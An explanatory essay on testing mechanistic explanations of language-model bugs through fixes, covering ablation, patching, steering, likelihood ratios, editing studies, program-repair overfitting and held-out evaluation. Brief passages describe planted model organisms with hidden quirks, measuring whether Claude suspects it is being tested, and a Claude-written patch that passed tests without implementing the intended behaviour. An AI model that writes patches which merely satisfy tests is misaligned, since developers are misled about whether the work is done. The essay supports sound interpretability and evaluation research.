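# Generalizing fixes as a test of mechanistic explanations of language model bugs

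## What is a mechanistic explanation of a bug, and what fix follows from it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training sets the billions of numerical weights behind those predictions, but developers mostly do not know what procedures the weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these procedures. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

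Language models, like other software, have bugs, which are errors that recur on the same sort of input. Several models have declared 9.11 larger than 9.8. Anthropic reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. These are naturally occurring bugs, meaning that they arose from ordinary training and nobody planted them. A mechanistic explanation of such a bug names the internal parts of the model that cause it and states what each part does. If the explanation is right, an engineer should be able to use it to decide what to change. A change chosen this way is a mechanism-derived fix.

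### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer of the model then updates that vector by adding to it. This running vector is called the residual stream at that token's position. The intermediate values the model computes are called its activations.

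Attention heads and neurons both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, averages their residual streams using those weights, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Neurons are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the strength of the response. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

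Since everything enters the residual stream by addition, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum:

logits = (starting vector + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs) × final matrix

A researcher can therefore calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered a given word's score. Components also affect the score indirectly, because later components take earlier outputs as input. For example, a head may contribute nothing directly to the answer but provide input that another head uses to produce it.

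Heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions, with each feature getting its own direction in activation space and only a few active at once. A feature here is a property of the input that a human would recognize, such as "this text is French". To recover these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of mostly zeros and then rebuilds the original vector from the list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature.

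Rebuilding activations from these features loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, run on activations rebuilt from 16 million such features, predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that these features were no better than plain neurons for locating where a model stores a particular variable. An explanation that names features therefore relies on an approximate decomposition. The term "component" will cover heads, neurons and features.

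### Ablation, patching and steering on an invented bug

Suppose a small model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". One attention head, the capital head, raises the logit of a country's capital, and here it adds 4 to Canberra. Another, the famous-city head, raises the logit of the country's best-known city, and here it adds 5 to Sydney. The rest of the model adds 1 to each, so Sydney's logit is 6 and Canberra's is 5. A researcher doesn't know any of this at first and has to discover it by intervening on the model. Finding the responsible components is called localization.

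Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. Setting the famous-city head's output to zero lowers Sydney to 1 and leaves Canberra at 5, so the model answers correctly. But zero is an arbitrary choice. Rai and colleagues warn that such a value may never have occurred in training, so the model's behaviour may change because later layers receive unusual input, not because the component is missing. Many researchers use the component's average output instead. This is usually safer, but it can also fail. If the real outputs lie around a circle, their average is in the middle, where no real output falls.

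Activation patching avoids this problem by using a value from another run of the same model. Suppose the model correctly completes "The parliament of Australia sits in" with "Canberra", and the famous-city head adds only 0.5 to Sydney's score on this prompt. The researcher records the head's output and inserts it into the failing run. Sydney's score falls to 1.5 and the error disappears. Inserting the head's output from the failing run into the correct run raises Sydney's score to 6 and causes the same error.

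Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these two directions test different things. Copying from a good run into a bad one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying from bad to good tests whether the good value was necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, disrupting only one changes nothing, so a necessity test misses both. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost contribution, which makes the main head look less important than it is.

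Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The capital head adds 4 to Canberra in both runs, so swapping its output has no effect, even though the model could not answer Canberra without it.

Steering changes the strength of a model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. Halving the famous-city head brings Sydney down to 3.5, which is enough. Another common form of steering adds a vector to the residual stream. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples, take the difference, and add it at a chosen strength. Steering real models is less predictable than the arithmetic here. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried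 to steer Claude Opus 4.6 to end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". It worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

A second prompt shows how switching a component off differs from turning it down. Suppose that on "The largest city in Australia is", the famous-city head again adds 5 to Sydney, while the capital head adds only 1 to Canberra.

| Change to the famous-city head | "The capital of Australia is" | "The largest city in Australia is" |
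|---|---|---|
| None | Canberra 5, Sydney 6: wrong | Canberra 2, Sydney 6: right |
| Ablation (output set to zero) | Canberra 5, Sydney 1: right | Canberra 2, Sydney 1: wrong |
| Patching (output from the parliament prompt) | Canberra 5, Sydney 1.5: right | Canberra 2, Sydney 1.5: wrong |
| Steering (output halved) | Canberra 5, Sydney 3.5: right | Canberra 2, Sydney 3.5: right |

All three interventions repair the bug, and two of them break something that worked.

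### Three strengths of explanation

Researchers use "explanation" for claims that range from modest to ambitious. The most modest only list the components responsible for a bug, for example that the famous-city head causes the Sydney error. The natural fix is to switch those components off or turn them down, which doesn't require knowing what they do. *RESCUE* (2026) takes this approach to recurring errors in school mathematics problems, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces models' strange behaviour on long runs of one repeated word to a few neurons that an engineer can disable.

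A stronger explanation gives each component a role. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a role should cover what makes the component active and what happens downstream when it is. For the invented model, the description might be "this head attends to the name of a country and makes the model more likely to answer with that country's best-known city, whatever the question was." Showing that a component matters does not establish its role, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the move from causal relevance to causal role as a separate inference.

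Knowing the head's role allows a more precise fix. The head is useful on questions about large cities, so the fix should change how it responds to questions about capitals by editing the weights that determine when it attends to the country's name. However, *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the place where information takes effect while the model runs, which activation patching can find, from the weights that are its source. The famous-city head may only be passing on an association from an earlier layer, in which case editing the head would not change the source of the error.

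The most ambitious explanation accounts for why training produced the mechanism. Perhaps the training text mentions Sydney alongside Australia far more often than it mentions Canberra. The fix would then be to change the data and retrain. Such explanations are scarce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has prioritized describing mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training itself, adds that most circuit studies look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in a larger model or in a training run with a different random seed.

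Researchers investigating the language-switching bug in Claude Opus 4.6 did get as far as the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool they had built, which translates activations into English descriptions, on five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each transcript, the descriptions referred to the language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian transcript, the references began before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

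The fixation was so persistent, and so little in the prompt explained it, that the researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such data and found it, which is good supporting evidence for their explanation. The obvious fix is to correct or remove those pairs, and retraining without them would test the explanation directly.

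This investigation traced the bug to the training data without identifying any responsible head or neuron. So the three kinds of explanation don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. A researcher can know where a bug came from and have little idea how the trained model produces it, or the other way round.

### Why natural bugs are harder to check than planted ones

Researchers can test interpretability methods by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the methods find it. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. How much they know in advance about the flaw's mechanism depends on how they planted it. Sharkey and colleagues describe models whose weights were compiled directly from a simple program, so the whole mechanism is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for finishing sentences like "When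 Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and could then score localization methods connection by connection. With ordinary fine-tuning, researchers know which behaviour they trained in and which data they used, but not which components now produce the behaviour.

Planted flaws may also be poor stand-ins for natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models by seven methods to show one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it to a similar degree, but the quirk was still much easier for interpretability tools to find with some training methods than with others. It was often harder to find when they had blended it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. Natural bugs come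 out of normal training, which suggests that the usual planted flaws make the tools look more effective than they are.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. One published set of organisms, trained to follow a hidden rule about buying cars, kept 85.7 percent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7 percent of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. In a second set of 19 organisms, a standard tool for reading activations worked better on organisms whose general knowledge had stayed closer to the original model's (a rank correlation of 0.76). At least for that tool, a damaged organism may be harder to study than an intact model with a natural bug. It therefore seems unsafe to treat success on planted flaws as either an upper or a lower bound on success with natural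 ones.

Nobody knows the true cause of a natural bug, so researchers can only test an explanation of it by checking its predictions. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a description of a component is a hypothesis until someone has tested whether it predicts the network's behaviour, and they complain that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem in studying whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, because no one can observe that belief directly. They altered the inputs in ways that should raise or lower the suspicion, and checked that their measure moved accordingly.

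The same approach works on the Sydney error. One explanation is that the famous-city head promotes the best-known city of any country. Another is that the model learned a single false fact, "the capital of Australia is Sydney", and this head outputs it. Switching the head off repairs the Australian answer under both explanations, and *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes the broader point that a successful restoration shows what an intervention can do, not how the failure naturally arises. Testing Turkey and Canada can separate the two explanations. Under the first, the model should also be drawn towards Istanbul and Toronto, and switching the head off should pull it back to Ankara and Ottawa, whereas under the second there is nothing to repair for those countries.

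A repair can therefore be evidence about the cause of a bug. The strength of that evidence depends on where else the repair works, what it breaks, and whether ordinary fine-tuning or a better prompt would have worked as well without any explanation. If a fix derived from a mechanistic explanation removes a naturally occurring bug, what does that show about the explanation? And what should we conclude if the fix works only on the cases used to build it?

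## Why is one successful fix weak evidence for an explanation?

A result supports an explanation only to the extent that it is more probable if the explanation is true than if it is false. Under the law of likelihood, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, called likelihoods, and not on their absolute size (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*). A result with a probability of 0.9 if the explanation is true and 0.8 if it is false is therefore much weaker evidence than one with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01.

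A fix usually has a good chance of repairing the reported case, whether or not the explanation behind it is right. In the invented model, Sydney scored one point higher than Canberra. Any change that lowers Sydney's score by more than one point, or raises Canberra's by more than one, corrects the answer, even if it acts on a component that had nothing to do with the error. The researcher has also seen the failing prompt and may have adjusted the fix until it worked.

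### A worked example

Suppose that, before trying any fix, a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the explanation that the famous-city head promotes the best-known city of any country. The researcher then tests the fix on the reported prompt, on rephrasings of it, and on prompts about the capitals of Turkey and Canada. All the numbers here are invented.

| The fix works on | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
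|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Rephrasings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| A predicted related class of errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.89 |

The first row comes from Bayes' theorem: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33. Each later row repeats the calculation, starting from the probability in the row above.

The fix was least likely to pass the test on Turkey and Canada, but passing it raised the explanation's probability the most, because the fix would rarely have passed if the explanation were false. If the fix had failed that test, the probability would have dropped from 0.56 to 0.36.

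Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier results. For example, the 0.3 for rephrasings is the chance that a fix based on a false explanation works on them, given that it has already worked on the reported prompt. This matters because a fix that has worked on one batch of rephrasings will probably work on the next whether or not the explanation is true. The odds should therefore be multiplied by a number close to 1 for each extra batch, which adds almost nothing. If the researcher instead multiplied them by 2.7 for each of two more batches, the explanation's probability would rise to 0.90 without anyone having tested a related error.

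The "false" column is harder to fill in than the "true" one because it covers several rival explanations. The model may have learned a single false fact about Australia. The fix should then work on rephrasings too, so testing them can't distinguish this rival from the famous-city explanation. Or the fix may have only disturbed one prompt, in which case it would usually fail on rephrasings. The 0.3 is an average over such rivals, weighted by how plausible each one is.

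Some statisticians, the likelihoodists, refuse to use averages of this kind because they don't consider them objective. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood altogether. A researcher can avoid part of the problem by naming a specific rival explanation, such as the single false fact, and working out what it predicts.

### Truthfulness edits that worked at random heads

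The 0.8 in the table was invented, but researchers can roughly estimate the real figure by applying the same kind of fix to randomly chosen components. This test is called a random-location control, and it has also been used for reasoning errors. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that the control's result can depend entirely on the kind of edit.

Wang and Veitch began by repeating an earlier experiment on truthfulness in the model Alpaca-7B. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer in the prompt is true. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes became the proposed location of truthfulness.

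The earlier experiment used a simple form of steering that added to each chosen head's output the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers. Only the strength had to be tuned. Separate language models then graded the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two grades, so a model couldn't do well by avoiding every question.

Wang and Veitch applied this same edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads and found that the 16 chosen heads scored much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. A researcher who stopped here would have reported a strong result with a proper control.

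However, the choice of heads and the design of the edit both relied on the same activations. At a head whose outputs are similar for true and false answers, the difference between the two average outputs is mostly noise, and adding it is unlikely to help. Editing random heads may therefore have failed because the edit was bad rather than because the location was wrong.

To separate these possibilities, Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best edit at each location. They took pairs of true and false answers and trained a small change to the weights that made the true answers more likely and the false ones less likely. In each layer, the change adds this to the residual stream:

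(a · o) × Wb

Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, and W is the existing matrix that writes that output into the residual stream. Training determines a and b. The vector b specifies what to add, and a controls how strongly to add it, depending on the heads' current output. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to particular heads by fixing the entries of b for all other heads at zero.

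Without that restriction, the trained edit gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the simple edit had. It did about as well when confined to the 16 chosen heads, and often as well when confined to the random heads that had done so badly before, so the chosen heads no longer had a large advantage.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at single heads, choosing 24 at random. Five of these edits worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. The sample is small, but if the same proportion held throughout the model, around 200 heads would each be enough on their own, and it would make little sense to call any one of them the place where the model stores truthfulness.

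The trained edit was about as likely to succeed at a random location as at the proposed one, so its success there was hardly evidence for the proposed location. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch think these heads may have more to do with the model's knowledge than with the text it generates, but they don't consider the result rigorous evidence even for this.

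The experiment covers one broad behaviour in one fairly small model, and truthfulness may be spread more widely than a specific bug would be. The edits were also less local than they sound, because the restriction applied to b but not to a. An edit that wrote through an uninformative head could therefore take its strength from informative heads in the same layer. Despite these limits, one clear counterexample is enough to show that "an edit here worked" doesn't safely imply "this is where the behaviour comes from", though the experiment doesn't show how often that inference fails.

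### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If localization identifies the right place, it should predict where an edit will succeed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on single facts.

Their localization method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies in activations from the run without noise, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore much of it presumably carry the fact.

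Earlier researchers had used averaged tracing results to decide where to apply their editing method, ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J could state correctly and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, testing the edit separately at nine layers. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

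The tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average score was 99 percent of the maximum at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Scores varied so little across these layers that localization had little to predict. But this can't fully explain why localization failed to predict edit success, because the result also held for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar subjects unchanged.

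Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The closest was Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even on this task, tracing explained only about 3 percent of additional variation, and a researcher would have done better to ignore it and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

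They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may therefore correctly show where the model carries the fact without showing where an edit can override it. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and two older models. Still, many bug fixes override other contributions in the same way. A patch that writes "Canberra" into the residual stream after a country's name would correct the Sydney error regardless of which head caused it.

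Causal tracing might also have been wrong about where the facts were. Researchers can't check this by comparing it with another localization method, because agreement between two such methods doesn't show that either is correct (*LACUNA*, 2026). Planting the information in a known place removes the doubt. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that did this for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Researchers could identify the planted location accurately, but knowing it did not predict which intervention would work better. The paper concludes that localization is insufficient for choosing what to edit, not that it is uninformative. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the assumption that confining an edit to located weights is a sign of effective removal.

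### How much freedom the edit has

The more freedom an edit has, the weaker the evidence its success provides about where the bug is. An edit with more freedom is more likely to succeed anywhere, including in places that have nothing to do with the bug, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

In the truthfulness experiment, once the activations had fixed a direction for each head, the simple edit had one adjustable number, its strength. The trained edit had 4,224 adjustable numbers at a single head (4,096 in a and 128 in b), and training adjusted all of them to produce truthful answers. With that many, it could create a way to reach the right answer that the original model never used.

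In the extreme case, a test would succeed whatever the explanation, so success is no evidence for it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test that researchers use to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher finds a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, changes both in corresponding ways, and checks that the outputs still agree. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the mapping can be any function. Even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, their mappings reached 100 percent agreement with an algorithm for completing sentences about who gave something to whom.

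Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes this problem, but this assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Any constraint on the mapping therefore needs its own justification. How complex the mapping needs to be may also be informative. As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could reach perfect agreement with simpler mappings, as one would expect if the network were gradually learning something like the algorithm.

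Trying many edits also makes it more likely that one will work by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 edits unrelated to the bug's cause, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of fixing the output on the reported prompt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the researcher reports only the edit that worked, readers will greatly underestimate how likely it was that some edit would succeed by luck.

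### What constrained edits and advance predictions can show

Interventions can still provide some evidence for an explanation. Ablation and patching leave the researcher almost nothing to adjust, and most components cannot repair an error under these conditions, so a successful repair is stronger evidence.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) used prompts in which a persuasive appeal had drawn a model away from the correct answer. Researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a run without the appeal. A single head recovered 67 percent of the lost probability in Llama, and one recovered 73 percent in Gemma. These heads still recovered the most when the appeal didn't name the wrong answer it promoted. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made the same kind of replacement while models reported where in a prompt researchers had inserted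 a concept. In every model, most heads had almost no effect, and a few had clearly larger effects.

Several of the heads that stood out have the same layer and head number in both papers, including layer 17, head 24 in Llama and layer 29, head 11 in Gemma. If the papers used the same versions of these models, the heads probably do something more general, such as selecting one item from a list. Calling layer 17, head 24 "the persuasion head" would then be misleading, even though that explanation would have passed the patching test.

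A constrained edit can also fail at the right location, because its values are crude or because a backup head takes over. Constraining an edit therefore lowers the chance of success when the explanation is true, but usually lowers it far more when the explanation is false. An edit that succeeds 60 percent of the time at the right location and 2 percent of the time elsewhere has a likelihood ratio of 30. One that succeeds 99 percent of the time at the right location and 90 percent elsewhere has a ratio of 1.1, even though it fixes the bug more often.

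This suggests a more favourable reading of the simple truthfulness edit than Wang and Veitch's, which treats the advantage of the 16 chosen heads as a by-product of a poor edit. An explanation of a bug concerns what the model does without edits, and the simple edit pushed each head along a direction that already separated true answers from false ones. Its success at the chosen heads is some evidence that later layers use the information there, but not that those heads alone control truthfulness. Because the random heads received noisier edits, the experiment can't show how special the chosen ones are.

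Predicting which errors a fix will improve limits the researcher's freedom in a similar way. Without a prediction, a researcher could try a fix on 50 kinds of error, see which five improve, and then think of a reason why those five belong together. Naming the five beforehand rules this out. Setting the strength of the fix on Australia and leaving it unchanged for Turkey and Canada also helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a parallel from John Worrall, a philosopher of science. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits. They can't then also count that pattern as support for the wave theory itself, but they can test the theory by using the wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment.

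Philosophers disagree about why prediction should matter. John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data adds no support in itself, and that such hypotheses merely tend to have other reasons behind them. Deborah Mayo's account seems the most useful here, because she holds that a hypothesis gains support by passing a severe test, one it would probably fail if it were false. Using the data to build the hypothesis doesn't always spoil the test. If a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the students' scores, the result has to fit the data, but it is also certain to be right. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) similarly proposes that fitting a theory to known observations is a defect only when the method does nothing to prevent overfitting, which means matching accidental features of those observations.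 A fix tuned on the reported case is therefore suspect as evidence for an explanation when the tuning would have succeeded even if the explanation were false.

### Overfitted patches in program repair

The same problem arises in tools that automatically repair ordinary programs. These tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, generate many candidate patches, and keep one that passes every test. Researchers had often evaluated the patches with the same tests used to create them, but *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used separate tests.

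"Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease? Overfitting in Automated Program Repair" describes a study of 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the instructor's tests. Every patch that counted as a repair passed all of those tests, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75 percent of the other set. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to repair faulty behaviour. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no better than the students.

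Language models write better patches, but these can still pass one test and fail others. In one experiment in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both patches and tests for real faults in large open-source projects. Of the 229 patches that passed their generated test at the first attempt, 50 (22 percent) failed the project's hidden tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the patches that had failed their generated test. Another 22 passed it, but 14 of those (64 percent) failed the hidden tests. Passing a generated test was much weaker evidence of a correct fix when the model had been able to revise the patch in response to that test.

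*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a narrow patch Claude wrote for a function that copies a series of data. The patch avoided the call that had caused the failure and passed all the developers' tests, but it did not implement the copying the developers intended. An engineer can discover this by reading the patch. Nobody can yet read a change to a model's weights in the same way, so researchers have to rely more on further tests.

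Both the number and the quality of those tests matter. Smith and colleagues found that patches generalized better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests to work from. When they instead built patches from the generated tests and judged them by the instructor's, the patches overfitted much more, even though the generated tests exercised every branch of the correct solution. The instructor had worked from the requirements, dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing a test from each.

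## How is a fix tested on cases it was not built from?

A researcher investigating a bug usually has more than one failing prompt. Suppose the invented model names the best-known city instead of the capital for many countries, such as Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada. The researcher uses some of these failures to find the famous-city head and decide how far to turn it down. The rest are held-out instances, meaning cases of the same error that the researcher didn't use to find the mechanism or to build or tune the fix. They can test the fix only if the researcher doesn't change it after seeing the results.

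### What to freeze before the test

Before running the fix on any held-out case, the researcher writes down the explanation, the components to change and the strength of the change. For the invented model, the record might read, "The famous-city head promotes a country's best-known city, whatever the question. We will halve its output and change nothing else." The record should also state how to prompt the model and what counts as a correct answer, because a lenient scoring rule can make a failed fix look successful.

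The researcher also splits the known failures into three groups: one for finding the components, one for tuning the fix and one for judging it. Judging a fix on the cases used to tune it exaggerates how well it works. For example, a researcher might try ten unrelated fixes on the same 40 failures and keep the best. If each fix would repair half of all failures in the long run, the one kept will on average repair about 62 percent of those 40, but only about 50 percent of 40 new failures.

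The split should be by country, not by prompt. If "The capital of Turkey is" is in the tuning group, "Turkey's capital city is" should not be in the judging group, because a fix tuned on one will probably work on the other.

When a frozen fix fails on held-out cases, the researcher can revise it. But those cases have then influenced the design, so testing the revised version requires new cases.

### Four sets of test cases

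| Test set | Example | Answer before the fix | Answer a good fix should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | "The capital of Turkey is" | Istanbul (wrong) | Ankara |
| Rephrasings and changes of format | "Which is Turkey's capital: (A) Ankara or (B) Istanbul?" | B (wrong) | A |
| Related errors, named in advance | "The second-largest city in Turkey is" | Istanbul (wrong) | Ankara |
| Near neighbours | "The largest city in Turkey is" | Istanbul (right) | Istanbul |

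New instances keep the wording of the original prompts but change the content, which shows whether the fix does more than correct those prompts. Rephrasings of those prompts should include changes of format, such as multiple choice or a question in the middle of a long conversation, because swapping a few words may leave the model's internal processing almost unchanged.

Related errors look different but should have the same cause if the explanation is right. The head supposedly promotes Istanbul whatever the question was, so it should also cause errors when the question asks for a country's second-largest city. Which errors count as related depends on how the researcher described the bug. Turkey was a related error when the investigation started from a single prompt about Australia, but it is just another instance now that the bug is described as "wrong capitals". A researcher who leaves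 the description vague can later present ordinary new instances as a successful prediction about a different class of error.

Near neighbours are prompts that resemble the bug but whose answers should stay the same after the fix. The most useful ones rely on the component that the fix changes. Halving the famous-city head could easily damage answers about large cities, but arithmetic questions would be a poor check because the head probably contributes nothing to them. Some neighbours should also test for overcorrection. The correct answer to "The capital of France is" is the country's best-known city, so a fix that merely discourages famous cities might make the model answer "Lyon".

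### Counting repairs and damage

The researcher runs every test case with and without the fix and counts two kinds of change. A repaired answer was wrong before and is right now. A broken answer was right before and is wrong now. Two rates follow from these counts:

net repair rate = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ share wrong before = (repaired − broken) ÷ wrong before

collateral damage rate = broken ÷ right before

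The net repair rate alone can leave out a lot about how a fix performs. Suppose two fixes are each tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 of which the model originally got wrong.

| | Repaired, of 100 wrong | Broken, of 900 right | Net repair rate | Collateral damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious fix | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Aggressive fix | 90 | 50 | 40% | 5.6% |

Both fixes raise accuracy from 90 to 94 percent, but the aggressive one has created 50 errors that didn't exist before.

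The net rate also depends on how many failures the researcher includes in the test. If half of the 1,000 prompts had been failures, the aggressive fix would have had a net repair rate of about 84 percent. With only 50 failures, the same fix would break more answers than it repaired, for a net rate of about −16 percent. Reporting repairs and damage separately lets readers calculate the net effect for the mix of prompts the model will actually face.

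When every test case is a failure, nothing can break, and the net repair rate is simply the share repaired.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose the frozen fix repairs 28 of 40 held-out failures, or 70 percent. Another 40 failures would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the result needs an interval. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as more reliable for small samples than the usual normal approximation, is:

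(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, this gives (0.748 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or roughly 55 to 82 percent. The fix could plausibly repair anywhere from just over half to just over four fifths of such failures.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval of 56 to 84 percent, but it is unreliable when the rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If the fix repaired all 40 failures, the familiar interval would run from 100 to 100 percent, implying no uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 91 to 100. With more data and less extreme rates, the choice makes little difference. In an example in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the familiar interval is 0.843 to 0.917 and Wilson's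 is 0.838 to 0.912. Reporting any interval would be an improvement, since Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that question-and-answer evaluations of language models usually have no error bars.

These formulas assume that the 40 cases are independent, and 40 runs of one prompt are not. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time unless small numerical differences between runs change it. Forty correct answers to one prompt should therefore be counted as one success in one case, which gives an interval of 21 to 100 percent instead of 91 to 100. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so repeating the prompt measures how reliably the fix works on that prompt, but not whether it works on any other.

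Rephrasings raise a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the 40 cases are ten countries with four wordings each, and the fix works on either all four wordings of a country or none. Then 28 successes amount to seven countries out of ten, and the interval widens to 40 to 89 percent. Real data usually fall between this extreme and 40 independent cases. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole countries, with all their wordings, instead of individual cases.

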